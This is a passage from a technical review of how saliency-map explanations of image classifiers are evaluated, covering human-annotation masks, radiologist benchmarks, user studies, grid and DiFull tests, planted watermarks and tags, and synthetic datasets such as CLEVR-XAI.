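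Adding up the ten drawings gives a human-attention mask, in which pixels marked by more people have higher values. Mohseni and Ragan compared these masks with LIME explanations of the Inception v3 network and found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. They blame the low precision on irrelevant regions in LIME's explanations, such as patches outside a cat. But they didn't check whether the network used those patches.

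Marks can also come from games. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) describes one in which players suggest important regions and then guess which regions earlier players suggested. In another, players see a blurred photograph and sharpen the parts they need to answer a question about it. This records which parts people choose to see clearly instead of asking them which parts matter, although they may have to sharpen a part to find out that it is useless. Eye tracking requires no deliberate marking. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, uses it to estimate which parts of a lighthouse photograph people find most relevant. However, people also look at things that don't help them recognise the object.

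### What happens to the water

The 2021 benchmark by Mohseni and colleagues is larger, with 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Ten Mechanical Turk workers per photograph drew around the areas that "explain" the object, and for living things they tended to choose faces. The researchers then deleted all marks outside the object's exact outline to correct for imprecise drawing, which also removed any background that people had marked on purpose.

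To score a map, they scale the map and the mask to run from 0 to 1 and compute

error = average over all pixels of |map value − mask value|.

Suppose that all ten workers mark the duck's head, five mark the water and four mark the rest of the duck. The mask's values are then 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and deleting the background marks changes the water's value to 0. The correct explanation of the duck classifier, scaled in the same way, gives 1 to the head, 0.5 to the water and 0 to the rest of the duck. In the 100-pixel photograph, with 5 pixels of head, 15 of water and 15 of the rest of the duck, the errors are:

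| Map | Error with all marks | Error after deleting background marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 0.06 | 0.135 |
| Whole duck, evenly coloured | 0.165 | 0.09 |
| Blank | 0.185 | 0.11 |

After the deletion, a blank map scores better than the correct explanation. With all the marks, the correct explanation scores better, but only because these imaginary workers gave the water the same weight as the classifier does. If none of them had marked the water, both columns would be the same.

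### How people rate the maps

Mohseni and colleagues tested their masks on 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using Grad-CAM maps for a VGG-19 network. Another 200 workers each rated ten of the maps from 1 to 10 for "how good" the AI was at explaining the object. The correlation between these ratings and the maps' scores (1 minus the error) was 0.428 when the maps were scored against the human-attention masks and 0.268 when they were scored against object masks. Scores from the human-attention masks therefore predicted the ratings better, but they accounted for only about 18% of the variation (0.428²), compared with 7% for scores from the object masks.

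This is evidence that the marks capture some of what people look for in an explanation. It isn't evidence about what the network used, because neither the workers who drew the marks nor those who rated the maps could check that. Mohseni and colleagues say that they assume the explanations are faithful and don't claim to measure faithfulness.

The ratings also had biases. No worker rated any map below 3, even though several maps scored below 0.3 on both kinds of mask. Most of these maps marked only one of several animals, and the workers may not have noticed that the others were missing. Workers also rated LIME's blocky explanations lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the difference did not match the errors measured against the masks.

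Most worryingly, Mohseni and colleagues conclude that people are biased, criticizing missing parts of the animal more than extra background. They fitted a line relating error to rating, and its slope was −0.306 for maps that missed much of the animal and −0.121 for maps that marked a lot of background. The slopes also depend on how widely each kind of error varies, so the exact difference means little. But if the bias is real, people might give a good rating to a map that covers both a husky and the snow, and overlook the classifier's reliance on the snow.

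### Radiologists compared with radiologists

Most people can't mark the evidence in a chest X-ray, so the public benchmark CheXlocalize uses radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and their outlines are the reference. Three others outlined the same findings separately and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark, and saliency maps are compared with that instead of with a perfect score.

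The benchmark compared seven explanation methods on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Grad-CAM, applied to the DenseNet121 network, generally located the findings best. Its average IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate.

Grad-CAM also did badly on support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, although the network detected these devices very well (an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Its maps are too coarse to trace a thin tube, even if the network responds only to the tube.

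Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, where its IoU was 128.1% higher. This probably has more to do with how hard it is to agree on the edges of a consolidation than with Grad-CAM. Even for enlarged hearts, on which the two groups of radiologists agreed best, their IoU was only 0.720. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

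As with photographs, a low score may come from the map or from the network, as the creators acknowledge. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A correct map would then mark the tube and miss the collapsed area. Adding more radiologists can't settle whether the map or the network is at fault, because that only measures how well the radiologists agree with each other. The later brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues adds to the doubt, since training brought the maps closer to radiologists' outlines without clearly improving the results of removal tests.

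### Do well-placed maps help people catch mistakes?

Researchers can also give people a task and see whether the explanation helps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay users saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw either the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label or a heatmap from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier.

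A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The researchers had altered the remaining third slightly to make the network fail. These are the users' accuracies, in per cent:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
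| Three training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the others by how common each type is in ImageNet. Automatically accepting or rejecting labels based on confidence was right for 80.8% of the photographs. Users who saw only the label and confidence were right for 84.8%, and those with heatmaps were right for up to 88.8%. But the heatmap that does not depend on the classifier also helped, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

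Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether better-placed heatmaps led to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with users' accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Some heatmaps had only two users, which makes the accuracy for each heatmap noisy and weakens any correlation. The comparison also covers only photographs the network classified correctly, so it can't show whether localisation scores predict how well people catch errors. Still, the results don't support choosing a method by its localisation score to help users.

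### Can people learn to predict the classifier?

How well people judge whether a label is right depends partly on how well they know dogs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding of the classifier more directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations, and repeated this twice with new examples. An explanation's utility is the accuracy of participants who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained without explanations, averaged over the three rounds.

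The study had three tasks. One used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, another a classifier for two families of leaves, and the third an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. After screening, 723 participants remained, about 30 for each method and task:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
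| Sliding square | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map of eye-catching areas, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

A human-attention mask would penalise maps that reveal the husky classifier's rule, because people would mark the animal and not the snow or grass.

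Colin and colleagues also found at most a weak relationship, possibly negative, between utility and scores on deletion, a removal test. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows where the classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support, utility was lower when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could explain much of that pattern.

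Two other studies found that people learn little from saliency maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that LRP maps helped people notice some features the network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports that 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

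Müller's review covers 68 user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect in at least one comparison, and 29.8% found that the maps made people do worse (many studies reported more than one result). The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little influence. Müller also notes that automated scores of faithfulness, or of similarity to areas that people selected, usually disagree with user studies. Only six of the studies used medical images, so there is little evidence on whether maps help doctors.

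### Scores that imitate human raters

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers train a model to predict how people would rate an explanation. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings from 24 people for 20 explanation methods. They asked six questions, including whether an explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the predicted class. They then trained a network, called the PASTA-score, on the answers to rate new explanations.

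For that question, the rank correlation between the best version's predictions and the most common human rating was 0.50. Individual raters reached 0.84, but this is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote helped decide the most common rating. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, the predictions' correlation was only 0.25. Grad-CAM ranks first and RISE second under the PASTA-score, while an earlier benchmark of human expectations reverses that order, although the paper calls the two rankings consistent.

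Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the score to change the explanations themselves. They replaced RISE's usual weight for each random mask, the class score, with

weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × class score.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. With some weight on the PASTA-score, the maps located objects slightly better. With λ = 1, the classifier has no influence. The maps then marked areas of interest that weren't there and missed others. Even these maps didn't always cover the whole object, so an object's outline isn't a reliable guide to what people like either.

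In another test, they chose the explanation with the highest PASTA-score for each photograph. These explanations had an average Faithfulness Correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods. They conclude that explanations can become more pleasing without becoming less faithful. But both values are close to zero, and the same measure found no differences between methods in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, so it might have missed a loss of faithfulness here.

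A score trained on ratings also depends on who gave them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey of students and researchers in which people with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet, while people without it preferred ACE. The PASTA-score was trained on ratings from only 24 people, and ratings from a different group might have led it to favor different explanations.

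### Does an explanation need to look right?

Human marks and ratings measure plausibility. They measure faithfulness only if the classifier uses the same evidence as people do, and finding out whether it does is one purpose of an explanation. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias to accept a map as correct because it marks what people would use.

Kazmierczak and colleagues reply that faithfulness isn't enough when somebody has to act on the explanation. A faithful map may be too confusing to use, and a radiologist with a minute per scan can't study thousands of scattered pixels.

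This is a good reason to care whether people can read an explanation, but a weaker reason to want it to match their expectations. Mohseni and colleagues cite studies in which deceptive explanations led people to accept wrong predictions and increased their trust. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, users who saw an explanation for an altered dog photograph tended to agree with the network's wrong answer.

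User ratings are a sensible way to compare changes that make a map easier to read without changing which regions it marks, such as clearer colours. They are a poor way to decide which regions to mark, because users could give a low rating to a map that correctly shows a wolf classifier relying on snow.

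## Can photographs be altered so that the right explanation is known?

An ordinary photograph doesn't show what a classifier used, but researchers can alter photographs to limit what it could have used. They have joined photographs into grids, pasted objects into new scenes, and added marks that predict the label. Each alteration makes part of the correct explanation known in advance, such as that the classifier used nothing in the bottom right corner, or that it used only the watermark.

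### Photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game joins photographs of different classes into one image, usually two rows of two, and asks for an explanation of one class at a time. The score for a class is

score = (positive importance inside its cell) / (positive importance in the whole grid).

This is relevance mass accuracy measured over a cell instead of the object's mask, so importance placed on the pond around a duck counts as correct. A map that spreads its importance evenly scores 0.25. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

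The assumption that only the duck's cell raises the "duck" score can fail. For example, the classifier could see a grid with a duck on a lawn, a boat on a lake, and two photographs without ducks or water. If the duck's head adds 0.6 to the "duck" score and the lake adds 0.3, the correct explanation puts two thirds of the importance in the duck's cell and scores 0.67, while a map that wrongly marks only the duck scores 1. This can happen even if the classifier confidently labels the boat photograph "boat", since high confidence only shows that "boat" scored much higher than "duck". Rao and colleagues show a real case with two species of dog, where the features of one dog raise the score of the other.

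*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind of mosaic that Fresz and colleagues later used to test reliability. Each mosaic combines four photographs, two of which show the target class. The Focus score is the share of positive importance that falls on those two, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5. Arias-Duart and colleagues wanted to avoid the unfamiliar images that grey patches create, and in a mosaic only the borders between photographs are unfamiliar. Of the six methods they compared, LRP and Grad-CAM were consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave explanations that did not depend on the class.

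Focus and the reliability check by Fresz and colleagues both rely on the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class. Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge that other photographs can contain such evidence, and they use the importance misplaced on those photographs to look for biases in the classifier. As with object annotations, this works only with an explanation method that we already trust.

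### Disconnecting the cells

Rao and colleagues' DiFull test avoids the assumption by changing the network. In the grid pointing game, the network processes the whole grid and averages its class scores over all positions, so every cell can affect every score. DiFull passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes the class scores. The "duck" score for the top left cell then depends on that photograph alone:

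f(x) = g(top left photograph).

Altering another cell leaves g unchanged, so that cell's importance is f(x) − f(x with the cell altered) = 0. The choice of fill no longer matters, because the difference is 0 whether the cell is blacked out, blurred or replaced with painted reeds.

A less strict version, DiPart, separates only the classification heads. The convolutional layers still run over the whole grid, so near a border they pick up pixels from the neighbouring photograph. Only DiFull guarantees that the other cells have no influence. In both versions, the bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

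Rao and colleagues generated 2,000 explanations per method for each test. They ran every method at three depths of the network: the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. These are the results for VGG11 and ResNet-18:

| Methods | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients | Close to chance at the pixels and better at later layers, where Integrated Gradients matches Grad-CAM | Almost perfect at every depth |
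| Grad-CAM and similar methods | Poor at early layers, much better at the last | Worse at the last layer than in the grid pointing game |
| Sliding square | Improves with depth | Good, with a slight decline at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM does worse on DiFull because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map responds equally to the duck's head in the top left and to another duck's head in the bottom right. Only the first head can affect the class score, so the derivatives are zero outside the top left. But Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the whole grid and multiplies the entire feature map by the result. Both heads therefore get the same importance, and Grad-CAM scores 0.5. Layer-CAM avoids this mistake because it doesn't average the derivatives.

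This is a definite error, which comparison with an object mask could not have established. It matters less in an ordinary network, where both ducks usually contribute to the score. The gradient methods' near-perfect results are also less impressive than they look, because the score's derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero, so these methods can hardly fail. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. A follow-up paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), describes success on DiFull as necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't show which part of the correct cell mattered.

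The comparison by depth shows that many published rankings are unfair. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it has to explain only the final step, and gradient methods to the pixels, where they have to explain the whole network. When researchers apply both at the same layer, much of the difference between them disappears. Blurring can also close the gap. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer after Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps with a window 257 pixels wide, more than half the width of the grid. A map blurred that much can show which photograph in the grid mattered, but not which detail of the photograph.

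The follow-up tested seven networks and added LRP, which did well in the grid pointing game at every depth. But this result depended on a setting that favours positive contributions over negative ones, and low values gave poor results. The follow-up also shows that rewriting a network without changing its output can make LRP give high importance to pixels with no influence.

### Objects pasted into scenes

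In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut ten kinds of object out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene. The dataset has 1,000 images for each combination, or 100,000 in total, and each image has two correct labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". They trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels.

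They then checked what each network needed. The object network was right for 91.1% of the images, 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, and 9.7% when the object was missing, which is about chance for ten classes. The scene network was right for 94.0% of the images, 95.5% without the objects, and 9.8% with only the objects. Objects are therefore far more important to the first network, and a good explanation method should show this. The model contrast score is

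contrast = (average importance of the object's pixels for the object network) − (the same average for the scene network).

The score compares two networks because the dataset doesn't determine how much importance the dog should get in either one. Suppose one method gives the dog 0.8 for the object network and 0.4 for the scene network, and another gives it 0.5 and 0.1. Both have a contrast of 0.4, but the first marks the dog quite strongly for the scene network, even though the dog isn't needed to classify the scene. A good contrast score therefore doesn't show that any single map is right. Testing only the scene network would not solve this, because a blank map would look perfect.

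Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, adding dogs to the images of one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and up to all ten for the last. Bamboo forest images had a dog in every network's training set. The dog was a strong clue for the first network, and removing it reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Once at least seven classes had dogs, removing the dog changed accuracy by at most two points. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely tracked these drops in accuracy, while the importance Guided Backpropagation assigned to it hardly changed.

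Another of their scores uses one network and compares two images, one with a pasted object and one without. The scene network does slightly better without pasted objects, so a dog should get less importance than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this expectation most often, although plain gradients had a low contrast score. The expectation is true on average but not for every image, because a dog may cover part of a wall that the network never used.

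### Marks that alone predict the label

A network trained on Yang and Kim's bamboo forests can use the dog, the bamboo or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this ambiguity by making the original contents of the photographs useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels by coin flip. Then they add a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph that now has the positive label. A network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one with an accuracy above 95% must be using it.

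An explanation's score is the share of its absolute importance that falls in the region where a mark could appear. This share should be close to 1 for an accurate network. The region has to include places where a mark is missing, because a network can also predict "negative" from an empty corner, and a correct map would then highlight that corner.

Zhou and colleagues altered photographs with watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness and hue. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods they tested on these networks consistently placed nearly all of its importance in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in the right region when that region covered 40% of the image. An evenly spread map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. LIME,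 for example, can hide a watermark and measure the effect, but it can't easily add one.

The share should also rise during training, as the network learns to rely on the mark. This trend was clearest for SHAP with watermarks and weak or noisy for most other combinations. The guarantee is also imperfect, since a network that is right 95% of the time may still respond to a bird's colour in a few photographs. Zhou and colleagues consider this too rare to explain the low scores.

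### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the mark, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. It switched more than 85% of the time in a network that had learned this shortcut and less than 10% of the time in a normal network. Such a shortcut works much like a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data to force a chosen answer.

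They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted feature, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. These are the results for the tag:

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
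| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods seem to find the tag when the network uses it, but the maps of networks that ignore the tag look almost as similar to the ideal map. For plain gradients on dogs, they look even more similar to it than the maps of networks that use the tag. A marked tag therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it. The high similarity values may partly come from the large blank areas that sparse maps share with the ideal map.

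The ideal map is also less certain than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Adebayo and colleagues kept the true labels, so a shortcut network could use the bones in the X-ray as well as the tag. The switching test shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but it doesn't rule out that the bones contribute too.

A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For hand X-rays without a tag, the maps of shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues say that maps with a similarity below 0.4 look rather different, but they conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. The user normally has no second network for comparison, and the difference doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the methods reliably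 revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. These are the median ratings of the shortcut network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Shown with the predictions | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
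|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a concept the user names, such as "tag", affects a class. Only people who saw TCAV results and knew about possible shortcuts tended to reject the network. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised doubts, but most people who saw them still didn't reject the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

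### Parts that carry no information

A test can also check whether a method marks an uninformative part of the image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) placed an MNIST digit above or below a block that contains only a square with two diagonals. The digit determines the class, and the other block carries no information about it. Gradient maps marked both blocks for ordinary networks, but only the digit for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

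Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. They prove it occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. But whether it is an error depends on what the map is meant to measure. A gradient measures how the network's output would change if the pixels changed slightly, and changes in the useless block could make it look more like a digit. Zhou and colleagues' rule would also count both positions as correct, since the digit can appear in either. The dataset is built so that the block doesn't help predict the label, but the network may still respond to it.

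The same difficulty affects *Feature salience* (2026), which uses 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training set, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so the watermark alone predicts the label 80% of the time. In another, half the photographs of each animal have the watermark, and in a third none do. The study concludes that explanations are driven by a feature's salience rather than by how informative it is for the task.

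The correct importance of the watermark is not necessarily zero when half of each class has it. The watermark changes the colours beneath it, and a network might detect it to correct for this. The watermark would then influence the output without predicting the label. The study calls this possibility suppression.

### From planted marks to ordinary photographs

A tag is an easy target because it is compact and can change a prediction by itself. Much of the evidence in ordinary photographs is spread out, like the texture of feathers, or overlaps with other evidence. A method that works on one alteration may not work on another. SHAP's results depended strongly on the type of alteration, and the methods that marked Adebayo and colleagues' tag did poorly on the blurred background.

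Zhou and colleagues studied overlapping evidence by keeping each original label with probability r instead of always flipping a coin. At r = 0.8, the bird alone allows an accuracy of up to 80%, while the mark still allows 100%. To divide the credit, they used Shapley values, which average what each feature adds with and without the other. The mark adds 0.5 to the accuracy without the bird and at least 1 − r with it. The bird adds at most r − 0.5 without the mark and nothing with it. The mark's share of the total is therefore

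share ≥ (0.5 + 1 − r) / (0.5 + 1 − r + r − 0.5) = 1.5 − r.

At r = 0.5 the mark must get all the credit, but a share of at least 70% is acceptable at r = 0.8, and at least 50% at r = 1, where every label is true. We therefore know the right answer less exactly as the photographs and labels become more natural. Even so, only SHAP with watermarks clearly showed the expected decline as r rose.

Yang and Kim say that success on their dataset doesn't guarantee correct maps for real images, but that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The second claim is usually fair, but a small mark isn't an easier test for every method. Each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard photograph, so a tag of 10 by 10 pixels has only 39% of the area of one cell. Grad-CAM could score badly on the tag and still correctly show that a network relies on a dog's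 head.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real classifier, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method marks that feature. The test is more informative if the planted feature resembles the one the real classifier is suspected of using. For example, a hospital worried about differences between scanners should plant a faint change across the whole image, because a method that finds a bright tag in the corner may still miss a change of that kind.

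## Do computer-generated images give a firmer answer?

A planted mark gives only part of the answer, because the researcher doesn't control the rest of the photograph. In a computer-generated image, the researcher decides what every object looks like and what lies behind it, and can render the same scene again with one thing changed. But the network may still use any clue that helps it classify the image. For the main generated datasets, researchers have inferred the clue from the task, built it into the training data, or measured its effect on the trained network.

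### Questions about a single object

CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues made to test explanations, contains 10,000 rendered scenes with 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey floor. The objects come in eight colours, two materials and two sizes. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. For 39,761 of the questions, only one object matters, and its mask is the ground truth. A question about another object in the same scene has a different mask, so a method that always highlights the most eye-catching object can't score well.

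The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. The table gives results for the correct answers. Mass is the share of a map's importance inside the mask, and rank is the share of its highest pixels that fall inside the mask:

| Method | Mass, right object | Mass, any object | Rank, right object | Rank, large objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
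| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Integrated Gradients puts 97% of its importance on objects but only 71% on the object the question is about, so roughly a quarter goes to other objects.

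Grad-CAM's very low mass may partly come from the scoring. The other methods generally got their best mass scores when Arras and colleagues squared the values while combining the three colour channels, so that a pixel with twice the importance counted four times as much. Grad-CAM's maps have no colour channels, so they skipped this step. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels, and on that score Grad-CAM ties with plain gradients for large objects. It is still last over all objects, probably because its grid is too coarse for the small ones.

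The settings also had large effects. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a reference image. Its mass was 0.27 with the black reference its inventors used, and 0.71, the figure in the table, with a reference in the average colour of the training images. SmoothGrad's mass would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings by looking at the masks, as they did with the rule for combining colours.

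The scores are meaningful only if the network uses the object in the mask. Arras and colleagues argue that the floor can't help because it looks the same in every scene, and that a question about an object's colour can be answered only from the object itself. When they kept only the colour questions, the scores hardly changed (LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.87). They conclude that the network focuses on the right object whatever the question. This reasoning is partly circular, because the evidence comes from the same maps that the dataset is supposed to test.

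They also concede that the network could use an object's shadow to recognise its shape, although the masks leave shadows out. Because the lighting varies between scenes, the network could also judge an object's colour more accurately by comparing it with the floor beside it.

Another 100,000 questions can involve several objects, in which case the task doesn't determine a single mask. If the question is whether any cube is the same size as the brown sphere, the answer depends on the sphere and a matching cube, and arguably on the cubes that don't match. Arras and colleagues made four masks for each of these questions, from narrow to wide. LRP's mass was 0.82 with the narrowest mask and 0.96 with the widest, which included every object.

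### What 99% accuracy proves

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, also use a task that determines the correct explanation. They generate pictures of cells together with masks of the features that distinguish the classes. Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) similarly place circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They vary each shape's colour, size, position and rotation at random. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the backgrounds in the test images do not appear in the training images. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the researchers infer from this that the shape's mask is the correct explanation.

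The networks must use the shape, because a network that looked only at the background would be right about one time in six. But 99% accuracy doesn't show that they use the whole shape. One network could recognise a filled triangle by its three corners, and another could be just as accurate using the angle of a single corner. If the triangle has 100 pixels and each corner has 10, the correct map marks 30 pixels for the first network and 10 for the second.

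Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 if a map is proportional to the mask and 0 if they don't overlap. For a map that marks k of the triangle's 100 pixels evenly, it is

k / (√k × √100) = √k / 10.

The correct map scores 0.55 for the network that uses three corners and 0.32 for the network that uses one. A map that colours the whole triangle scores 1 for both networks, although it is wrong for both. A researcher could tell the networks apart by covering two of the corners and running them again, but not by comparing their accuracy on intact triangles.

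The researchers also say that marking the background is "definitely an error", because the background doesn't predict the class. It doesn't on average over many images, but in a single crowded scene, a triangular roof might slightly raise the "triangle" score, and a correct explanation of that score would then mark the roof. High accuracy shows that such effects seldom change the classifier's answer, but they can still contribute to the score.

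Domeniconi and colleagues built the dataset mainly to judge tests of explanations. They computed how closely each test's results correlate with cosine similarity, and their own test, ARCC, did best. ARCC combines a removal test called ROAD with measures of how small a map is and how much it changes when the method explains the masked image again. When they repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset that measures what the network uses, ARCC was no better than ROAD alone. ARCC's lead on the shapes may therefore depend on the reference, since a score that rewards small maps has an advantage when the correct answer is assumed to be a small shape.

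### Training a network to follow a rule

Accuracy is better evidence when the test images separate the possible clues. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 12 combinations. The researchers labeled the combinations by a rule, trained a network on them, and tested it on each combination separately.

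If the rule is "answer 1 when the large box is present", a network that relies on the letter will fail on some combinations. The trained networks were right at least 90% of the time on every combination they had to learn, and nearly always on most of them. This is much stronger evidence than a single accuracy figure, but it doesn't show whether a network uses the whole box or just one of its corners.

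Two of the seven rules are simple and depend only on the large box or only on the letter. The other five involve several objects. In one of them, if the large box is present, the answer is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 otherwise. If the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

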